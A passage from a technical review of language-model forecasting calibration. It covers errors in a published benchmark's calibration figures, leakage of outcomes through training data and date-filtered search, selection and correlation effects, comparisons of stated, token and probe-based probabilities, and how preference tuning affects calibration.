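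GPT-5.2 evidently read it that way. Of its 300 numbers, 299 were in the upper half of the scale, yet it answered "yes" only 69 times. If the numbers were probabilities of Yes, its accuracy would have been about 41%, but Nel reports 65.3%, based on the written answers. Here is the same check for all five models, calculated from the published tables.

| Model | Numbers in upper half of scale | "Yes" answers | Accuracy if numbers meant chance of Yes | Reported accuracy |
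|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 | 109 | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 180 | 72 | 52% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 222 | 81 | 51% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 257 | 96 | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 299 | 69 | 41% | 65% |

Claude mostly followed the instruction. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek seem to have switched between the two readings.

The reliability table mistakenly treats every number as the chance of Yes. Its "accuracy" column is the share of questions that resolved Yes. Multiplying GPT-5.2's figures in that column by the number of forecasts in each bin and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of Yes outcomes. So GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395 is just its average number, 80%, minus the 40% of questions that resolved Yes. If 80% of the questions had resolved Yes, the same mistake would have made the average gap disappear.

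A number far from 50 in either direction probably means the model was confident in its answer, which makes a better estimate possible. 10 and 90 already count as equally confident in Nel's separate table of average confidence, so subtracting the reported accuracy from these averages gives the average overconfidence. The published averages for right and wrong answers and the spread of the numbers are also enough to recalculate the Brier score approximately.

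| Model | Published ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Published Brier | Recalculated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 4.5 points | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 9.4 points | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 12.3 points | 0.347 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 14.8 points | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 16.0 points | 0.346 | 0.26 |

The correction greatly reduces the measured overconfidence but does not eliminate it. The standard error of each accuracy figure is a little under 3 points, so the gap is clear for every model except Claude. Claude was probably overconfident at the extremes too, since 19% of the events it put at about 5% happened, and only 70% of those it put at about 95%. The middle column is not an ECE. A correctly computed ECE would be at least as large as these gaps, but calculating it requires the individual forecasts.

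The other two conclusions are less well supported. A constant base-rate forecast scores 0.24 on these questions, so three of the models beat it, though Kimi only barely does. GPT-5.2, which was the main evidence that reasoning harms calibration, no longer stands out as the worst calibrated. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the largest gaps, but the five models come from five companies, and Nel did not run any of them both with and without reasoning.

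At the end of January 2026, the public record for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* showed only the original version and no correction. The developer of *GlassBallAI*, a dataset of Gemini's forecasts of market prices, issued a correction for a similar problem in July 2026. The dataset's "confidence" field had recorded how certain the evidence was rather than the probability that the forecast direction was right, so it was unsuitable for computing ECE. The developer added a separate field for that probability.

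### Outcomes in the training data

KalshiBench is a backtest, meaning the questions had already resolved when the models answered them. Backtests are popular because they give results at once, but they only work if the model has no access to the outcomes. Nel used questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, and lists October 2025 as the training cutoff (the date at which a model's training data ends) for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which leaves no margin between the cutoff and the first outcomes. There is little sign that this helped the two models, because they were right on only about 65% of the questions, and answering "no" every time would have been right on 60%.

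Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that these dates don't guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events. The researchers asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It replied that it knew of no meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that the model might have guessed, since in October the press had already discussed a possible visit. They recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question.

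Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not eliminate leakage. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved before any of the models' cutoffs with their scores on questions that resolved after all of them. The instruction removed only 48% of the difference. Nearly all of the written reasoning made no mention of later events, so reading it is not a reliable way to detect leakage.

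Later questions might be harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is good evidence that later training data helped, but DeepSeek-V3.2 may have known more about the background to the events without knowing how they turned out.

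The usual test for leakage is to check whether a model scores better before its cutoff than after it. This test can give false positives, because a model's training data goes out of date and its scores can fall without any leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied the test to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the outcomes could have been in the training data, but four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, relative to the human crowd.

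Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leakage by further training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

They model a leak as moving the honest forecast $p$ some fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome $y$:

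$$p_{\text{leaked}}=(1-w)\,p+w\,y$$

If a leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the actual outcome, the squared error falls to $(1-w)^2$ of what it would have been without the leak. A leak that moves the forecast halfway therefore removes three quarters of the squared error. In the experiment this formula worked fairly well, though it overstated the effect on the hardest questions.

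A partial leak of outcomes makes a calibrated model look underconfident, and it can hide another model's overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% to each of 100 events, of which 60 happen. If a leak moves each forecast halfway toward the outcome, the 60 events that happen get 80% and the other 40 get 30%. The Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.06, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.24 because the events given 80% always happen and those given 30% never do. If the leak is complete, every forecast is 0% or 100% and correct, so the ECE is zero again.

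It is hard to tell how much this affects published results. Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden drop in performance at a model's cutoff, which stale knowledge should not cause. They found one for GPT-5.5 of 0.078 in Brier score, compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known. This may overstate the leak, because the same kind of estimate was about double the true figure in the experiment with planted outcomes. They found no significant drop at the cutoffs of the other leading models, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

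### Search results from the future

A model with web access can also look up the answer. Researchers usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter to each question's opening date and collected about 100 pages per question. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

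Some pages had changed since their publication date. A search on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024 returned a 2017 missile database whose owners had kept adding launches, and a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page does not always help. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer, as with a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that contained no war.

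El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, forecast 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that did not leak the answer and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked it. The effect in a typical backtest is probably smaller, because the leaky condition used only about five pages, all of them leaky, and only questions for which a page giving the answer existed. The same model also judged which pages leaked. The experiment did not measure calibration, but a backtest with this problem partly measures how well a model finds answers, and the resulting probabilities are weak evidence of how it would handle real uncertainty.

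Search rankings can reflect later events even after every page with later information is removed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Those pages could be old, but today's ranking system may well have ranked them highly because of what happened later.

The Polymarket backtest by Afifi and colleagues also filtered search results by date. A large leak seems unlikely there because the Gemini and Claude models did so badly without the market price.

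### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because the answer is already known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

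Writing questions from old news articles can also distort measurements of calibration, because news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer is Yes, but nobody would have thought to ask the question before the body was found. A sensible forecaster would give a probability well under 1%, and would look very poorly calibrated on a dataset full of such questions. A model that had learned how these datasets are built would look much better. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset, and it answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly without any news, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

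Live tests avoid most of these problems. Prophet Arena, for example, records each forecast before the event resolves, so neither the training data nor the search results can contain the outcome. The model also cannot infer the outcome from the fact that the question was chosen. The drawback is that researchers must wait, sometimes for months, before they can score the forecasts.

The choice of when to publish can still distort a live test. If researchers stop counting results in October, a question about whether something will happen by December is included only if it has already happened, because a No can't be confirmed until the deadline. The models' forecasts will then look too low even if they are perfectly calibrated over the full set. Prophet Arena also stopped counting on a fixed date, but the effect there is probably small, because most of its events were sports, whose result dates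 are mostly known in advance.

### Related questions counted as independent

Forecasts for markets on the same event, like those in Prophet Arena, tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a single surprise in inflation can make forecasts wrong in three markets on whether it will exceed 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Suppose a bin contains 300 forecasts of 70%. If the outcomes are independent, the observed frequency has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If the forecasts fall into 30 groups of ten, and all the outcomes within a group are always the same, the standard error is 8.4 points, the same as for 30 independent forecasts.

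The standard correction comes from the social sciences, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for tests of language models. Miller applies it to average test scores, but it works equally well for the calibration gap in a bin. Let $r_i=y_i-p_i$ be the difference between outcome and forecast, $\bar r$ its average over the $n$ forecasts in the bin, and $c$ an event. Then

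$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(r_i-\bar r)\Big)^2}$$

The correction adds the errors within an event together before squaring, so errors in the same direction build up and errors in opposite directions cancel. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. The correction can also make the standard error smaller. For example, only one team can win a championship, so if a model's probabilities for all the teams add up to 100%, its errors across them add up to zero.

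KalshiBench reduces dependence between its questions by taking at most two from any recurring series. But questions about different events can still depend on the same thing, such as who wins an election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a whole series of later tosses lands heads two thirds of the time or one third. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% for every toss, which is correct on average. But the observed frequency will be near 67% or 33%, so this forecaster will look about 17 percentage points off however many tosses there are. A forecaster who guesses that the series favors heads and always says 67% has an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated. The only remedy is to repeat the test over separate periods, so results from one football tournament or one autumn of Kalshi questions are limited evidence of a model's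 calibration.

### Lopsided questions

Calibration figures also depend on how many of the questions resolve Yes. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, and none of the 0.5% forecasts do, so this forecaster is worse calibrated than the first.

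This example is less damning than it looks. The second forecaster gave the front-runners a combined chance of about 50%, which could be exactly right over many conclaves, so the poor calibration may just be chance in a single election. The resulting ECE is also only 0.01, the same as for a forecaster who knew nothing about the cardinals and gave each of them 0%.

When nearly all the answers are No, almost any forecaster who gives low probabilities will have a low ECE, so it is risky to compare ECE across benchmarks. In KalshiBench, 40% of the questions resolved Yes. Prophet Arena contains more long shots, and a model could have a lower ECE there for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would include the reliability diagram and the number of forecasts in each bin, so that readers can see whether a low ECE comes from forecasts across the whole probability scale or mostly from the low ones.

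## Are stated probabilities or token probabilities better calibrated?

Nearly all the calibration figures so far come from probabilities that models wrote in their answers. Other ways of getting a forecast from a model can give very different numbers for the same question. In tests on real events, tuned models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than their token probabilities, largely because of the point at which researchers read the token probabilities. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity did better still, but they had the advantage of learning from thousands of known outcomes.

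### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The prompt contains the question and an instruction to finish with a probability, and a program extracts the number from the answer. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, as long as the model gives a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models' confidence, counts unreadable answers as a separate kind of failure.

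A token probability comes from the step before the text appears. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher asks for a Yes or No and reads the probabilities of those two tokens at the point where the answer begins. Other tokens usually get some of the probability too, so the researcher normalizes:

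$$p=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. It assigns a probability of 0.42 to "Yes" as the first token of its answer, 0.28 to "No" and 0.30 to other tokens, such as "It" or "Based". The forecast is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.28), or 60%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate this, but many commercial services don't expose token probabilities.

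Sampling requires only the model's text output. The researcher asks the same yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of Yes answers as the forecast. Seven Yes answers out of ten give a forecast of 70%. This takes ten queries instead of one, and ten samples can produce only eleven different forecasts.

A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, into a probability. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but requires access to its activations and a large set of resolved questions that the model has answered.

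Token probabilities can be poor forecasts when a model reasons before answering. Suppose the model in the example first writes three paragraphs about inflation and concludes that a cut looks more likely than not. The probability of "Yes" as the next word might then be 0.97, against 0.01 for "No", which normalizes to 99%. This is a bad forecast of the rate decision because the model would almost certainly write "Yes" whether its reasoning supported a 60% or a 95% chance of a cut.

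*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more generally that a system's probability of producing an answer shouldn't be expected to equal its confidence in that answer, because a system that is 60% confident in an answer will be right most often if it gives that answer every time. This seems right for chat models, whose tuning rewards good answers, and it applies equally to estimating confidence by counting how often an answer appears across samples. The argument is weaker for base models, which learn to match how often one piece of text follows another. But even if a base model matched those frequencies perfectly, its probabilities would only reflect what people write about events, which can differ from how often the events happen.

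### Early comparisons used questions with known answers

Four older papers shaped this debate, and none of their main comparisons involved future events. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and used the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using its actual success rate on each type of question as the target. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence.

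Later studies disagreed about which was better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a likely reason: an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer and stated confidence fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and measured the answer's token probability. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

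The change reversed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. Averaged over all 20, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.433 and token confidence about 0.31 in both contexts. The result of Tian and colleagues therefore did not hold for these small models. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, so a comparison that doesn't report its exact prompts is hard to interpret.

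Small models are also particularly bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. On some questions in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, models' token confidence was too high, but their stated confidence was even higher, averaging 25 to 60 points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

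### Stated and token probabilities on the same future events

The most direct evidence on forecasts comes from Dai and colleagues, who needed baselines to test a method for correcting forecasts. They used 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models. Six tuned open-weight models forecast each question using both a stated probability and a token probability. For the token probability, each model wrote a rationale, then answered Yes or No. The last column below shows the share of token forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

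| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token | Brier, stated | Brier, token | Wrong calls, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.144 | 0.262 | 0.174 | 0.261 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.216 | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

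Stated probabilities had the lower ECE for all six models, and the gap was widest for the larger ones. Token probabilities did worse because nearly all of them were close to 0% or 100%, so they added little information to the models' yes-or-no answers. This is why the three token columns are almost equal in every row. When forecasts are that extreme, a wrong one has a squared error of about 1 and a right one about 0, so the Brier score and the ECE both roughly equal the share of wrong forecasts. Dai and colleagues also explain the gap this way, and say that the rationale pushes the token probabilities to the extremes.

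The loss was almost entirely in calibration. For five of the six models, the two methods were within about 0.02 of each other on a common measure of discrimination, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The token method was 0.05 worse for the sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B. Token probabilities of 98% and 99.9% were both far too high, but apparently still ranked events usefully. A correction fitted to past outcomes might therefore recover much of the loss.

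Stated probabilities did better than token probabilities in this comparison, but they still weren't good. Only 17% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141, better than any of the six models scored with either method. Claude Sonnet 4, for which the researchers had no token probabilities, scored 0.146 with stated ones. The experiment also tested token probabilities only after a written rationale, when they should be at their worst, so it doesn't show how they would compare if read straight after the question.

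Averaging ten stated probabilities from the same model slightly lowered the Brier score for all six models and the ECE for five, by between 0.003 and 0.020. Forecasts that varied more from one attempt to the next tended to have larger errors. The models' reported confidence in their forecasts was much less informative, and higher confidence did not reliably go with lower error.

### Counting yes-or-no answers

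Yang and colleagues tested sampling with stronger models on a subset of 100 Prophet Arena events. They compared the benchmark's usual stated probabilities with the share of Yes answers in ten attempts. They also tried a count that weighted each answer by its confidence score. Each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score.

| Model | Stated | Count of ten | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.020 / 0.165 | 0.071 / 0.239 | 0.046 / 0.181 |
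| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.036 / 0.166 | 0.110 / 0.231 | 0.067 / 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.046 / 0.173 | 0.071 / 0.241 | 0.050 / 0.189 |
| Grok 4 | 0.117 / 0.186 | 0.115 / 0.238 | 0.091 / 0.205 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.153 / 0.196 | 0.129 / 0.267 | 0.125 / 0.214 |

Counting made the ECE clearly worse for the three models whose stated probabilities were well calibrated. For the other two, counting lowered the ECE slightly, and weighting lowered it further or left it about the same. The Brier score was much worse for every model, rising by 0.052 to 0.074 with the plain count.

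The coarseness of ten samples, which Yang and colleagues blame for the loss of accuracy, can explain only part of it. If a model answered Yes with exactly its stated probability $p$, the random error from counting ten answers would add $p(1-p)/10$ to its expected Brier score. That is at most 0.025, less than half of the smallest loss in the table. The rest must arise because the models did not answer Yes in proportion to the probability they stated. *Express Your Doubts* predicts this, since it makes sense for a model that puts an event at 70% to answer Yes every time.

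The comparison is probably biased toward stated probabilities, though, because a model can copy the market price from its prompt into a stated probability but can't express it in a single Yes or No.

The researchers also tried three rewordings of the prompt for stated probabilities, and no model's Brier score changed by more than about 0.01. ECEs changed more, by up to 0.033 for Llama 4 Scout, but some of that is noise because there were so few events. GPT-5 had the lowest ECE and Llama 4 Scout the highest under every wording. This stability is reassuring given the large swings that Kim and Kang found in token probabilities, although their models were much smaller and their questions were factual.

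### Rounded and clustered numbers

One weakness of stated probabilities is that models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100* (also titled *Rescaling confidence*), asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to exam, mathematics and trivia questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

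Rounding alone does little harm to a forecast. Rounding a calibrated probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points and adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Rounding matters more for rare events. If a model gives 5% to events that happen 1% of the time, a bettor who trusts it will pay up to five times what each contract is worth.

Clustering is more serious, because when a model gives easy and hard questions the same number, that number can't show which answers are more likely to be right. When Dai and Wang switched to a coarser scale of 0–20, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better for every model they tested, but the gain was small for the best one, GPT-5.2. Unusual ranges such as 0–73 did not eliminate the preference for round numbers. All the questions had known answers and many were easy, so event forecasts may well cluster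 less near the top of the scale.

One remedy is to combine stated and token probabilities. When a model writes "70", it also gives some probability to other numbers, such as "60" and "80", and a program can average all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If "70" has a weight of 0.5, "60" has 0.3 and "80" has 0.2, the forecast is 69%. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used this idea in a system and reported a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o used in the ordinary way. But the system also searched for news and applied a correction learned from other resolved events, so the result does not show that the weighting helped.

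Token probabilities may also be unreliable, since a model might give a number a higher probability just because it is common in text. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) rejected using the token probabilities of numbers partly because "10%" is more common in text than "11%".

### Reading a forecast from the model's activations

If a model's words distort its confidence, its activations might represent it more accurately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) tested this. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the study's main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, by further training Qwen3-8B for forecasting.

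The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset of forecasting questions with short free-text answers. One example is which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terrorism offence (the correct answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court). The prompt usually includes up to five news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states the probability that its answer is right. Another language model then checks whether the answer matches the correct one.

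To train the probes, the researchers collected one response to each of about 52,000 training questions and labelled it right or wrong. They ran the prompt and reasoning through the model, recorded the activations of one of its 36 layers, and condensed them into a fixed set of numbers. Each probe converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to minimize the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The version they chose uses activations from layer 21 near the end of the reasoning and condenses them by measuring how they vary together across the text.

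They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and trained the probes for these models on 11,835 responses to 3,945 questions. The discrimination columns show the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
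| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Answers given with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with about 75% were right only 44% of the time. The probe removed most of that error but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. It was also better calibrated than stated confidence on two sets of questions from other news sources, though by a smaller margin. On the Al Jazeera set, its expected calibration error was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

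For the GLM models, the probes also seemed to improve discrimination, but a probe can benefit from an answer the model has already drafted in its reasoning. Without such cases, the improvement for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer statistically significant. For GLM-4.5-Air, which had drafted probabilities rather than answers, a clear improvement remained.

The main problem with the comparison is that the probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, while the stated probabilities had no similar adjustment. For Eternis-Forecaster, whose stated probabilities discriminated just as well as the probe, simply relabelling 93% as 70% and 75% as 44% might have improved calibration as much as the probe did. A separate experiment on competition mathematics supports this. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, corrected stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143),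 although the probe discriminated better.

The ECE figures are also less precise than they look. The 3,020 test responses for Eternis-Forecaster are ten attempts at each of 302 questions. If the attempts at a question were always right or wrong together, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of around 0.06. The attempts varied, so the ECE that chance could produce is lower than that, but the probe's 0.044 may still be mostly noise. The researchers also appear to have chosen this model's probe layer and type using results on the test questions, which would make the probe's results look somewhat better than they should. They used separate validation questions for the GLM models, and the differences in ECE for those models are far too large to be due to chance.

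### How much does the reasoning change the forecast?

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the forecast depends on written reasoning. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. Its stated confidence barely changed. Across questions, average confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and reasoning did not systematically raise or lower it. The immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

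On two thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, whether or not that answer was right. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. This fits the pattern in Dai and colleagues' token probabilities, which were extreme after a rationale, and suggests reading token probabilities before the model reasons. Those earlier probabilities were informative. In the third of questions where they were most concentrated, the immediate answer was right 54% of the time, compared with 9% in the third where they were most spread out. But the experiment did not compare their calibration with that of stated probabilities.

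Reasoning could improve forecasts much more if the model decided what to search for. Here, the news articles were already in the prompt, so the model had no research to plan, and many of its errors came from missing information.

The written reasoning did not reliably show what moved the forecast. Removing a single news article from the smaller model's prompt changed the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between two ordinary attempts. The probe's output tracked changes in the forecast more closely than the text did, so probes may be useful for checking forecasts even where they don't improve calibration.

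### Which method for which model?

With a commercial chat model, the only practical options are usually to ask for a probability or to sample several yes-or-no answers and count them. Asking for a probability is better on present evidence. Averaging several stated probabilities is a better use of extra queries than counting yes-or-no answers.

With a tuned open-weight model, stated probabilities are clearly preferable to token probabilities read after reasoning. Training a probe takes several thousand resolved questions of the right kind, and the GLM results suggest that it is worthwhile when stated confidence is very poor. Correcting the stated probabilities is a sensible first step, since it is much easier and doesn't require access to activations. All the probe results on forecasts concern free-text answers from fairly small models, so it is uncertain whether they apply to yes-or-no events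 or to the leading models.

Token probabilities suit base models, which haven't been trained to follow an instruction to state a number. But there is almost no good evidence on how well calibrated those probabilities are for real events. Yuan and colleagues used token probabilities, mostly from base models, but compared them with a crowd-based target rather than with outcomes. The missing experiment would compare stated probabilities with token probabilities read before any reasoning, using yes-or-no questions about future events, in both a base model and its tuned version.

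## Does preference tuning damage calibration?

On exam questions, preference tuning usually makes a model's token probabilities too extreme. It is unknown whether tuning also damages forecasts of real events, because no published study seems to compare a base model and its tuned version on the same resolved forecasting questions. The reasons to expect damage come from how pretraining and preference tuning each score a model, and from tests before and after tuning on questions with known answers.

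### Why base models tend to be calibrated on text

Developers train a base model to predict each next token in a passage, adjusting it to reduce its log loss. Because the log score is proper, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows passages of that kind.

Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% in many similar passages, but the next word is "Yes" in only 60% of them and "No" in the rest. Its average loss on that word is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. A gap this regular is easy to learn to correct, so little of it should remain after long training.

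Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved a version of this for whole answers. A model's confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its confidence levels, such as turning every 70% into 60%, would lower its loss. The proof doesn't show that training finds all such improvements, so this is an assumption, though a plausible one for simple adjustments on questions that resemble the training text. The model must also be able to tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer, because it has to adjust its first token.

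They then ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including some with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples.

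### Why good calibration on text doesn't guarantee good forecasts

A base model's forecasts reflect what people write about events, so if it writes "70%" after a question about an election, that number will be calibrated only if the people who write such numbers are. A commenter called Sune made this point under dynomight's 2023 blog post, *Are language models good at making predictions?* Another commenter added that a base model will round its probabilities to the nearest 10% if people do.

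The token probability of "Yes" is a more natural forecast to take from a base model, but the proper-score argument applies only to text like the training text. That text doesn't describe events after the cutoff, so training can't have removed a systematic error in forecasts of them. The model may even be overconfident about these events. By the time it trains on a document about an event, it has often been trained on another that reports the outcome, so it may learn a level of confidence that is too high for events that haven't happened yet. This is speculative, and the size of the effect is unknown.

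### How tuning changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores each complete answer, regardless of the probability the language model assigned to it.

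A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one isn't a proper score. As *Express Your Doubts* argues, a model then does best by giving the more likely answer every time. In practice developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between "Yes" and "No", and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the tuned model's best probability for "Yes" satisfies

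$$\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{1-p_{\text{tuned}}}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}}{1-p_{\text{base}}}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

With $\Delta$ twice as large as $\beta$, a base probability of 60% becomes 92%.

The problem is the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning can improve calibration when the reward is a proper scoring rule, as it did for Afifi and colleagues.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, also uses the log loss, so it should do less harm than preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave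 the worst calibration of the methods compared.

Tuning with a proper score can still damage calibration. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reported that instruction tuning greatly improved the accuracy of Google's Flan-PaLM but made its likelihoods worse calibrated. Tuning with the log loss, a proper score, favours calibration on the tuning examples, but other questions may be quite different from those examples.

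### The early before-and-after tests

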